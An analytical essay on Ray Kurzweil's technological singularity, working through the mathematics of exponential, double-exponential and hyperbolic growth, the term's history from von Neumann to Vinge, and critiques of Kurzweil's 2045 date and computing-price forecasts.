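# Kurzweil's singularity: progress that seems infinitely fast to humans

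## The word "singularity" and the growth curves behind it

Ray Kurzweil uses the term "technological singularity" for a coming period in which technology advances so fast that the rate looks infinite to people with unenhanced brains. He says explicitly that the rate stays finite, which raises the question of how a finite rate can look infinite to someone.

Kurzweil is an American computer scientist and futurist who developed the first software able to read printed text in any ordinary typeface. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a company working on links between brains and computers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, gives his two main forecasts. He expects that by 2029 an AI will do everything any human can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence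 a billionfold by merging with machines, which he calls the Singularity. He made the 2029 prediction in 1999, according to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian reprint of a Popular Mechanics article.

The word has recently spread from futurism to business. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have also said it has begun. Kahn defines the singularity as a turning point when AI drives technological change faster than humans can keep up. Both this definition and Kurzweil's compare the pace of change with human ability, but Kahn's is much easier to meet, because people can fall behind progress that seems far from infinitely fast.

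### Four kinds of growth

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, often because its values grow without bound. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) uses the example y = 1/x. At x = 1 the value is 1, at x = 0.1 it is 10, and at x = 0.001 it is 1,000. At x = 0 there is no value, because division by zero is undefined. The function is said to "go to infinity" because it passes any number, however large, before x reaches zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where in theory matter has zero volume and infinite density. Kurzweil adds that the forces would be finite, though extremely large, anywhere they could actually be measured.

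The function 1/x becomes a growth curve when x is the time remaining until some date T. The resulting function, 1/(T − t), grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at T, its finite-time singularity. People arguing about the singularity confuse hyperbolic growth with three other kinds of growth.

Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each unit of time, as in 1 + t. Exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor, as in 2^t, which doubles every time t rises by one. In double exponential growth the exponent itself grows exponentially, as in 2^(2^t). The table compares these three with hyperbolic growth, using T = 10.

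| Growth | Formula | t = 0 | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 9.9 | t = 9.99 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t | 1 | 6 | 10 | 10.9 | 10.99 | 11 |
| Exponential | 2^t | 1 | 32 | 512 | 955 | 1,017 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | 2^(2^t) | 2 | 4.3 billion | 1.3 × 10^154 | 4 × 10^287 | 1.3 × 10^306 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(10 − t) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 100 | no value |

The hyperbolic curve is the smallest of the four for most of the way, but it is the only one that reaches infinity at a finite time. It overtakes the double exponential only when t comes within about 10^−308 of 10. So a curve with a singularity can rise far more slowly than curves without one until shortly before it reaches infinity.

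Doubling times show why. The hyperbolic curve in the table takes 5 units of time to double from 0.1 to 0.2, then 2.5 units to double again, then 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into exactly 10 units. On the exponential curve every doubling takes one unit, so only ten fit into the same period. Doublings on the double exponential curve also get shorter, taking 1 unit to go from 2 to 4, then about 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 units for the next three. But they shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, and only finitely many happen by any given date.

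*Machines of Loving Grace* derives the name "Singularity" from a function that has shot off toward infinity, in this case the rate of progress, but then describes Kurzweil's trend as exponential. An exponential is finite at every date, so the trend has no singularity of the kind the name refers to.

### The word before Kurzweil

The earliest known use of the word in this sense comes secondhand, from a memoir of the mathematician John von Neumann that his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote for the American Mathematical Society after von Neumann died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam was summarizing the conversation rather than quoting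 it, and in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer he described the memoir's first draft as "written in haste" (Ulam, 1957), so the exact wording should not be given much weight.

That conversation was about the acceleration of technology in general and of the way of life built on it. It did not mention intelligent machines. Kurzweil quotes the sentence as von Neumann's own, leaves out the words about the mode of human life, and reads it as a statement that progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only "ever accelerating", which fits every curve in the table except the straight line. If either mathematician meant "singularity" strictly, an exponential is the wrong curve, because it has no singularity at any date.

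The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". Here it is machine intelligence that runs away, and faster technology follows from it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. (Kurzweil prints the passage at the head of a section and stops just short of the proviso.)

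Good's argument leaves open whether capability would grow exponentially or reach a mathematical singularity, which depends on how quickly design time shrinks. Suppose each machine is twice as capable as its designer. If every design job takes a year, capability grows exponentially and reaches 1,024 times its starting level after ten years. If the first job takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the times add up to two years, and capability grows without limit as the two-year mark approaches.

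Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, linked the word "singularity" to a mechanism, the creation of intelligences greater than our own. He first published the idea in a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*. He wrote that people would soon create such intelligences and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". He had a professional reason to notice, because writers who tried to set a realistic story more than a century ahead found that they could not.

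Ten years later he gave a fuller version at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that when minds greater than human drive progress, it will be much faster and will include creating still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He listed four ways such minds could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if they arose before 2005 or after 2030.

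Vinge distinguished his singularity from von Neumann's idea, which he took to be about normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it fast technology would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

But a looser sense was already in use by 1989, when the magazine *Analog* printed Marc Stiegler's story *The Gentle Seduction*. In the story, the singularity is the time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm us. The story credits the notion to Vinge, but the dictionary's extract mentions only the rate of change and the people who fail to match it, not superhuman minds. This is the closest of the early uses to the sense Kurzweil would make famous. Kahn dates Kurzweil's adoption of the word to the 2005 book, but Kurzweil was using it at length by 2001.

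### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects such a rate because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each stage of an evolutionary process supplies tools that speed up the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) applies this law to both living things and technology, and treats technology as the continuation of biological evolution. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now they design new computers faster by using existing ones. Because the gain at each stage depends on what earlier stages have built up, the speed, cost-effectiveness and power of the process grow exponentially.

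The double exponential comes from a second feedback loop. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and labour into improving it, which raises the rate of exponential growth. Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of speed per thousand dollars for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a scale where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

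Kurzweil accepts the obvious objection that exponential growth runs out, but only for a single technical approach, or "paradigm". Such growth follows an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling, as when rabbits released in Australia multiply until they have used up the food and space. He argues that overall growth continues as a "cascade of S-curves", each new one starting as the last flattens. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, gives computing as an example. During the 1950s engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further and still hold a vacuum. Transistors, which by about 1960 already had a strong niche in portable radios, then replaced them. As a paradigm matures, pressure builds and research money flows to possible replacements, so a successor is usually already in use somewhere before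 the old method stalls.

Kurzweil counted five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The four transitions between them are evidence that a field can keep advancing after one method reaches its limit. But four transitions in one industry are weak support for a law covering all of technology, and they do not guarantee a fifth. Kurzweil accepts that the capacity of matter and energy to compute sets an ultimate limit, but he expects it to matter only after this century.

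Kurzweil (2005) also puts the law into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book. He writes V for the power of computation per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which means that knowledge grows exponentially. If the resources going into computing, N, also grow exponentially, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to N times V, the solution is a double exponential. The equations include no ceiling on growth, so both results depend on the assumption that each paradigm gives way smoothly to the next, which the model cannot establish.

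Kurzweil calls simple proportionality a conservative assumption, since innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. In the general rule dW/dt = W^a, where W is knowledge, simple proportionality means a = 1 and gives exponential growth. Growth is slower when a is below 1; for a = 1/2, knowledge grows only as the square of time. When a is above 1, even at 1.01, the solution has a finite-time singularity, and a = 2 gives exactly the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t). Dropping the conservative assumption can therefore lead to infinite knowledge at a finite date, not just a steeper curve.

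In the appendix, Kurzweil rejects this case because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine given finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. The first reason is a sound objection to a literal infinity, but it also applies to an endless double exponential, which would eventually outgrow any finite stock of resources. The trends don't settle the matter either, because the doubling times of three years, two years and one year are rounded figures that fit both a double exponential, where the doubling time shrinks by a constant factor per decade, and a hyperbolic curve, where it shrinks by a constant amount.

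Kurzweil still chose the curve that stays finite. It is steeper in 2045 than in 2035, and steeper again in 2055. 2045 has no special status in the formula, so whatever sets that year apart must come from the people observing the progress.

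## How Kurzweil defined the singularity from 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil's fullest definitions of the singularity combine a growing quantity, an observer, and a judgment about how the growth looks to that observer. The quantity is the rate of technological change, the observer is a human with an unenhanced brain, and the judgment is that the growth looks infinite or like a break in history.

Four texts show how Kurzweil changed all three parts between 2001 and 2024. Two of them are his 2001 essay on the law of accelerating returns and *The Six Epochs*. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) then clarified the term for Kevin Kelly, a technology writer who had criticized the 2005 book's arguments about exponential growth. He defined it again in *The Singularity is Nearer*, the book's 2024 sequel.

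| Year | What grows | Who observes it | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | The rate of technological change | People today, and unenhanced people in the future | Infinitely fast, a rupture |
| 2005 | The rate of technological change | Mainly unenhanced people in the future | Infinitely fast, a rupture |
| 2006 | The power of information technology | Anyone looking ahead from before the singularity | Hard to see past |
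| 2024 | Human intelligence, through merging with AI | People at today's level of intelligence | Hard to comprehend |

### From infinite speed to incomprehension

Kurzweil's earliest wording, from 2001, is his boldest. He wrote that as exponential growth continues into the first half of the century, it will "appear to explode into infinity", at least to contemporary humans with their limited and linear perspective. He also described the singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", when technology seems to advance at infinite speed. But he added that, mathematically, there is no discontinuity and the growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

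The 2001 essay describes two groups to whom progress might look infinitely fast, for different reasons. The first is its readers, whom Kurzweil calls "contemporary humans." Accelerating change surprises them partly because they expect future change to come at the pace of the recent past, a habit he calls the intuitive linear view. Anyone can correct this habit by doing the arithmetic, as Kurzweil believes he has. The second group is unenhanced humans who live through the singularity. Kurzweil asks whether there is a point where humans cannot think fast enough to keep up, and answers that for unenhanced humans there clearly is. Arithmetic will not help them, because the speed of their brains is a permanent limit.

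*The Six Epochs* first defines the singularity without reference to an observer, as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". Two pages later, it describes how that change will look. Growth rates will be finite but "so steep as to appear essentially vertical", and the changes they bring will seem to rupture the fabric of human history. Kurzweil specifies that this will be the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity", which means people of the future, not his readers in 2005. He also reprints the 2001 sentence about infinite speed almost word for word, but drops the one about exploding into infinity.

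In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil dropped the image, writing, "So discussions of infinity are not relevant." He said the word "singularity" compared the coming transformation to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from which no signal gets out, because people find it difficult to see past the transformation. He agreed with Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event.

The reply was consistent with his earlier texts in that he had never claimed growth would actually become infinite. But he had twice used infinite speed to describe how growth would look, and now he told Kelly that the metaphor had nothing to do with infinity. He had already used the event horizon to explain the word in his *Epilogue* (2005) to the same book, which also says that the capabilities of a future intelligence "may appear infinite for all practical purposes" to ours. Kurzweil (2006), *Reinventing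 humanity*, published in the magazine *The Futurist* three months before the reply, defined the singularity by fast and irreversible change, without mentioning infinity. He was using several descriptions at once, and when criticized he kept the ones that were easiest to defend.

Kurzweil also comes closest to a literal infinity in the *Epilogue*. He estimates that the universe can support at most about 10^90 calculations per second, but speculates that a future civilization might create and colonize other universes, in which case its intelligence could eventually exceed any finite level. He observes that mathematicians describe singularities in the same terms. The comparison fails because a finite-time singularity passes every level before a fixed date, and Kurzweil gives no reason to expect intelligence to do so.

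By 2024 Kurzweil had changed his definition. He writes that people will merge with AI, and that this will expand their intelligence and consciousness so profoundly that the result is difficult to comprehend. "This event is what I mean by the Singularity," he writes. He repeats that rates of change will not become infinite, and says he chose the metaphor because it captures "our inability to comprehend" such a radical shift with our current intelligence. The definition had begun to change well before then. *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011), a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports that he forecast a billionfold expansion of intelligence and "a point beyond which it's hard to imagine".

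So the definition had changed from a rate to a level, from how fast technology advances to how much intelligence there is. On an exponential curve the two grow in proportion. The function 2^t rises at about 0.69 times its own value per unit of time, so when the level has grown a thousandfold, the rate has too. But people have to watch things change to judge a rate, while to judge a level of intelligence they have to make sense of a mind far more capable than their own. They might fail at that even if the mind had stopped improving years before.

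Kurzweil also gave incomprehensibility a larger role in his definition over time. Progress can look infinitely fast and still be comprehensible, just as light seems to cross a room instantly although physicists know its exact speed. In 2001 he attributed the idea that nobody can comprehend the singularity to others ("some would say"), and replied that humans have enough power of abstraction to make meaningful statements about life afterwards. In 2005 he gave the same reply, but added that the difficulty of comprehending the singularity was one reason for its name. In 2024 that difficulty is the only reason he gives for the name.

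### Why the definition needs an observer

The curves stay finite and, as Kurzweil conceded to Kelly, "an exponential looks the same everywhere". Growth can look extraordinary at one time and ordinary at another only when compared with something growing at a different rate. In his reply, Kurzweil used the early internet as an example. Its predecessor, the Arpanet, went from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, and only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten years later, the network went from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and the world changed. Both periods saw three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the network was much larger relative to the human population in the second period because the population had grown far less.

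In Kurzweil's definition of the singularity, the human brain stays the same. He estimated in 2001 that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. That makes 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one person and 2 × 10^26 for ten billion people. He wrote that biological thinking is "stuck" at about that level. *Reinventing humanity* rounds the figures to 10^16 and 10^26 and adds that even genetic engineering would not change them appreciably. *The Six Epochs* acknowledges that the brain can rewire itself more than scientists used to think, but says that the skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections, which work several million times more slowly than electronic circuits.

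The exact speed of a human brain matters little to the argument. The *Epilogue* allows up to 10^19 calculations per second for one brain, a thousand times the usual figure, but a technology that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years. It matters much more that the brain's speed is constant, because anything that grows exponentially eventually far exceeds a constant.

However, the definition is about what people can follow, which can change even if their brains' capacity in calculations per second does not. Brains have hardly changed in the past five thousand years, but people understand far more than they did, thanks to writing, mathematics and the division of labour. Kurzweil makes a similar point in 2024, when he describes technologies from papyrus to hard drives as extensions of the brain's abilities. If so, a person who uses a library is already a little enhanced, and the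 line between enhanced and unenhanced people is less clear than the fixed figure of 10^16 suggests.

The human observer also has a part in Kurzweil's answer to an objection. Some critics argued that accelerating progress would eventually become too fast for humans to follow, and that it therefore could not happen. The idea, presumably, is that people make technology and cannot invent things faster than they can think, so that progress has to level off at the speed of human thought. In *The Six Epochs* Kurzweil accepts that unaided humans will not be able to follow. But he denies that progress will depend on them. Machines will take over the work of improving technology, including their own designs, and the acceleration will continue without human minds to slow it down. (He illustrates this with a thought experiment about a thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than today's.)

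This answer separates the people who watch progress from the minds that produce it. While humans do the inventing, somebody understands each invention, even if nobody understands them all, and progress cannot get far ahead of the people producing it. It can look infinitely fast to humanity as a whole only when something other than unenhanced humans produces it. The definition therefore depends on the forecast that machines will take over research. If they never do, human thought will limit the rate of progress, and it will never look infinitely fast, however smooth Kurzweil's charts have been up to then. He thinks the separation has already begun, writing in 2024 that technology produces results for some tasks that exceed what people can understand.

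### People who merge with machines

Kurzweil expects at least some people to keep up with this progress. In 2001 he wrote that the singularity looks like an abrupt break "from our currently limited perspective", and he emphasized the word "currently". He expected people to be able to understand more as they merge with their technology and become vastly smarter.

*The Six Epochs* repeats this and illustrates it with a dialogue. Molly, a woman living in 2004, says she already has trouble keeping up and asks how she will manage at the pace of the singularity. George, a machine intelligence from 2048, offers to be her assistant. Molly suspects he will keep her happy but uninformed. He replies that she will be able to understand what he is doing if she really wants to, though this turns out to require enhancing her. He will be devoted to her even if she prefers to stay as she is.

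Kurzweil's 2024 definition includes the proviso. He writes that people will enhance their cognition "quickly enough to adapt" as the transition happens. He expects that in the 2030s they will be able to connect the upper ranges of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to computers in the cloud.

If technology doubles in power every year and the observer stays the same, the ratio between them grows 1,024-fold in ten years. If the observer also doubles in power every year, the ratio does not change, and progress looks as ordinary at the end of the decade as at the start. Kurzweil has reason to expect the rates to match, since the added part of a merged mind would also be information technology. In 2005 he predicted that machine intelligence inside the brain would at least double in power each year. But he also has to assume that the biological part won't hold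 the rest back, because a person who must approve every decision at the speed of a neuron gains little from a faster processor.

If people who merge with machines keep up, only those who refuse to merge would see progress as infinitely fast, and Kurzweil doubts that they would either. In *The Singularity*, a talk on the Edge website from around 2001, he asked what the singularity will look like to people who want to remain biological. He answered that they "really won't notice it", except that machines will seem to be their "transcendent servants". Looking after humans would take up a tiny fraction of the machines' mental output, and biological humanity would not notice much of the rest.

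This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 chapter, in which the same unenhanced people see a rupture in the fabric of history. Both statements could be true if these people see the rupture only when they try to follow what the machines are doing. But then most of them would never see anything unusual, and saying that progress looks infinite to them would mean only that it exceeds human capacity by an enormous factor.

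### Where the date 2045 comes from

Kurzweil defines the singularity by what people can follow, but dates it by how much computing power exists. In *A singularity q + a*, a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil (2005) writes that technical progress will become so fast that unenhanced human intelligence cannot follow it, and that this "will mark the Singularity". This is close to Kahn's looser definition. Kurzweil dates the event to 2045, and describes the nonbiological intelligence created in that year as a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

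The date comes from the third chapter of the 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs the calculation step by step:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
- By then the world will be spending $10^12, or a trillion dollars, on computing every year. That pays for a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year will add at least 10^26 calculations per second.
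- This equals Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains together. He does not count it as the singularity, because it does not yet amount to a profound expansion of human intelligence.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. A trillion dollars will then buy 10^35, which is a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil had already used the landmark in the last step in his 2001 essay, where he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of the whole human race around 2049.

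AI Impacts finds it unclear why a billionfold advantage should mark the singularity. Machines that match the whole human race in the early 2030s would seem disruptive enough, and Kurzweil does not explain why they would not be. The billionfold figure might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive ought to have happened. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil counts the computing power built in a single year when he needs the total in use, although the two would be similar if machines last only a few years.

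The choice of a billion as the threshold affects the date only slightly. On Kurzweil's figures, capacity grows a thousandfold every four to seven years between the early 2030s and 2045, so a threshold of a million would put the singularity at about 2040 instead. The year 2045 also has little to do with any particular event, since the calculation includes nothing that first happens at a billion.

The calculation also doesn't measure how fast progress looks to people. It uses the human brain only as a unit of computing capacity. It doesn't estimate how much change a person can notice or absorb in a year, or compare that limit with the rate at which new technology arrives. If the owners of all those computers used them to render films, the world would still meet the criterion in 2045, but an unenhanced person would see very little technological change. People could also lose track of progress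 long before machines had a billion times their capacity. Kurzweil says elsewhere in the book that intelligence requires more than hardware, and he expects the study of the brain to supply the software in time, but he calculates the date from hardware alone.

He has kept the 2045 date ever since, but the factor attached to it has changed. In 2005 he used a factor of a billion to compare one year's new machines with all human brains. In a later version of the forecast, which Recurrent Ventures' *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* quotes, he applied it to people who merge with machines. The introduction to the 2024 book refers to millions of times the computing power that biology provides, and the publisher's description refers to a millionfold increase, which is about a thousand times less than the earlier factor.

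Figures in the 2024 book also count against the original calculation. According to AI Impacts, Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s is 10^26 to 10^29 calculations per second of new capacity a year. To reach 10^35 by 2045, computing power per dollar would then have to double 20 to 30 times in about thirteen years, or once every five to eight months. Kurzweil reports that a dollar now buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, or between 13 and 14 doublings, and puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. He concludes that progress is on schedule for 2045. But at that rate, computing would reach 10^35 between about 2059 and 2072, even if it met his figures for the early 2030s on time. Higher spending or better software could close some of the gap, but the 2005 calculation holds spending at a trillion dollars a year and leaves software out.

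## Kurzweil's growth figures and the rates they imply

Kurzweil dated the singularity from the growth of computing power, but he also estimated the pace of progress. His best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, where one year means the technical advance made in a calendar year at the pace of the year 2000. In the mailing-list post *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Fehlinger (2000) recalls hearing the claim in a keynote speech that summer.

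In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) bases the figure on the rule that the paradigm-shift rate, which measures how often people replace one fundamental technical approach with another, doubles every decade. Under this rule, progress in 2045 would be much slower than the word "infinite" suggests.

### Twenty thousand years in one century

If the rate in 2000 is 1, the rate t years later is 2^(t/10). Integrating this rate gives the total progress since 2000, which is 14.43 × (2^(t/10) − 1) years, where 14.43 is 10 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. For the whole twenty-first century the total is 14.43 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years. The same integral over the twentieth century gives 14 years.

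Kurzweil puts the twentieth century's progress at 25 years in the 2001 essay and 20 in the 2005 book. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection for the book's fifteenth anniversary, reprints two essays, one with each figure. The table compares his numbers with the integral and with a cruder sum that counts each decade at its end-of-decade rate.

| Quantity | Kurzweil | Integral | End-of-decade sum |
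|---|---|---|---|
| Years of progress in the 21st century | 20,000 | 14,800 | 20,460 |
| Years of progress in the 20th century | 20 or 25 | 14 | 20 |
| Ratio between the two centuries | about 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Calendar years for 100 years of progress | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| Calendar years for the first 20 years of progress | 14 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Calendar years for the next 20 | 7 | 6.6 | 5 |

The cruder sum reproduces three of Kurzweil's figures almost exactly, so he may have calculated them that way. It overstates the century's total by 39% because it treats a decade that starts at rate 1 and ends at rate 2 as if it ran at rate 2 throughout. His figures of 14 and 7 calendar years are closer to the integral. The error barely affects his argument, since a total of 14,800 years would have made the same point.

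For the singularity, the rate of progress matters more than the total. In 2045 the rate would be 2^4.5, or about 23, times that of 2000, and a year of progress at the 2000 rate would take 16 days. In 2100 it would be about 1,000 times the 2000 rate, and the same progress would take eight and a half hours. But doubling every decade also gives a 23-fold speed-up between 1955 and 2000, and people who lived through those years did not generally find progress infinitely fast, so something else would have to make it seem that way in 2045.

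Fehlinger ran into the same problem when he tried to work out how the 20,000 years of progress would be spread over the century. He fitted a slightly steeper curve, which reaches 26 times the 2000 rate in 2045, and then started it from earlier dates. Robert Heinlein's novel *The Door into Summer*, written in 1956, has household robots in 1970. They still had not arrived by 2000, although such a curve implies about 300 years of progress since 1956, measured at the 1956 rate. Fehlinger wrote that such comparisons make the impressive numbers "start to look a little fluffy".

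*How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, applies the rule to the past. Doubling every decade means growing by about 7% a year, and it makes each decade's progress equal to all the progress before it. The ten years to 2002 would therefore have brought as much progress as the whole period from 1,000,000 BC until then. The post rejects this on any reasonable definition of progress. The rule also implies that all technology before 1900, including farming, writing, railways and the telegraph, amounts to five days of progress at the rate of 2000.

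Kurzweil can answer that the acceleration is itself speeding up, as he wrote in 2001. If so, doubling would have taken longer than a decade in earlier centuries, and those centuries would account for more of the total progress. But the ten-year doubling time would then describe only the period around 2000, and he would need a separate argument for extending it to 2100.

### Bess's objection

In the 2005 book Kurzweil writes that the world will make twenty years of progress in fourteen years, by 2014, and then another twenty in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, continues the halving to 3.5 years, 1.75 years and so on. The fifteenth interval lasts about eight hours, and Bess calls it a palpable absurdity that the world would go through all the technological change of the twentieth century in that time.

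The series is even worse than he says, because the intervals never add up to more than 28 years, so infinitely many of them would fit in before 2028. The rate of progress would follow the hyperbolic curve 28.9/(28 − t), where t is the number of years since 2000, and become infinite in 2028. In December 2026, the world would be partway through twenty years' worth of progress that began that April and would end the following February.

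But the halving does not follow from Kurzweil's rule. For each interval to be half as long as the last, the rate would have to double over 14 years, then over 7, then over 3.5. Under the rule, the rate doubles every ten years, so successive blocks of twenty years of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years. The second interval is about half the first, which makes the figures look like the start of a halving series, but the third is two thirds of the second and the fourth is three quarters of the third.

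Later, block number n takes roughly 14.4/n years. The intervals shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so only finitely many blocks finish before any given date. The last one before 2100, number 738, would still take a week.

Bess therefore refutes a natural reading of Kurzweil's wording, but not the rule itself. Bess's broader point, that real exponential processes come to an end, does apply to the rule. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, stops once it has consumed or scattered its fuel.

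### The model behind the double exponential

Kurzweil claims that progress in general follows an ordinary exponential, but that computing follows a double exponential. His model starts from V = c₁W, where V is the computing power a fixed sum buys and W is knowledge of how to build computers.

With spending on computing, N, growing as c₃e^(c₄t), the equation for knowledge is

dW/dt = c₂NV = k e^(c₄t) W, where k = c₁c₂c₃.

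Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left and k e^(c₄t) on the right. Integrating from 0 to t then gives

W = W₀ exp[(k/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)],

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. The exponent contains an exponential, so this is a true double exponential, and V is the same curve multiplied by c₁.

The 2001 essay contains an algebra error. Kurzweil ends with V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t) and calls it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), whose growth rate rises linearly instead of exponentially. At t = 10, 2^(t²) has 31 digits, while 2^(2^t) has 309. The essay also sets initial knowledge to zero, and in these equations knowledge that starts at zero never grows. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* corrects both mistakes.

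Even a correct solution depends on its assumptions. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already tried a stronger assumption than V = c₁W in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that computing power grows exponentially with knowledge, V = e^W, and found that both become infinite at a finite date. He thought this assumption was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

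Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that under the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), x grows as a double exponential but stays finite at any finite time. Kurzweil's appendix has the same equation, with the logarithm representing a network effect in which each user gains a little when the network grows. Moravec also found that if the term (1 + log x) is squared, x becomes infinite in finite time.

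### The fitted formula and real prices

Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to his data on twentieth-century machines:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

Here S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y. The doubling times in the table follow from the slope of the formula in each year.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
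| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2.3 × 10^58 | 4 months |

The curve is still finite in 2100, when computing power takes four months to double. The formula also doesn't match the book's main date, 2045. Kurzweil's calculation for that year assumes that $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second, about forty times what the formula gives. The formula reaches that level in 2049.

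The model doesn't explain the formula either. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending. The growth rate in the formula rises 3.4-fold in a century, so spending should have risen 3.4-fold too. Kurzweil put spending at about $1 trillion a year in 2005, which would imply roughly $300 billion a year in 1900, when computing meant mechanical calculators and census machines. Spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, so the extra money sped up progress far less than the model assumes.

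Recent prices test the formula on data Kurzweil did not have. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) lists Nvidia's B200 AI chip at $40,000 for 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. That is 5.6 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000, about 1/900 of what the formula gives for 2025. The formula gives the B200's level for late 2015.

Kurzweil used constant dollars, so correcting for inflation since 2000 would cut the gap roughly in half. He also said that his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. Adjusting fully for both would leave computing only about five times behind, but most of the second adjustment would count the same saving twice, because the B200's 16-bit operations are already the kind that neural networks use.

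Growth rates make a cleaner test because they don't depend on what counts as a calculation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 grew by about 49% a year, doubling every 21 months (with an uncertainty range of about 16 to 27 months). *To Store or To Regenerate?* finds that the price of 16-bit computing falls by 30% a year, so performance per dollar doubles every 23 months. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years and release prices double about every five years, so performance per dollar doubles about every two years.

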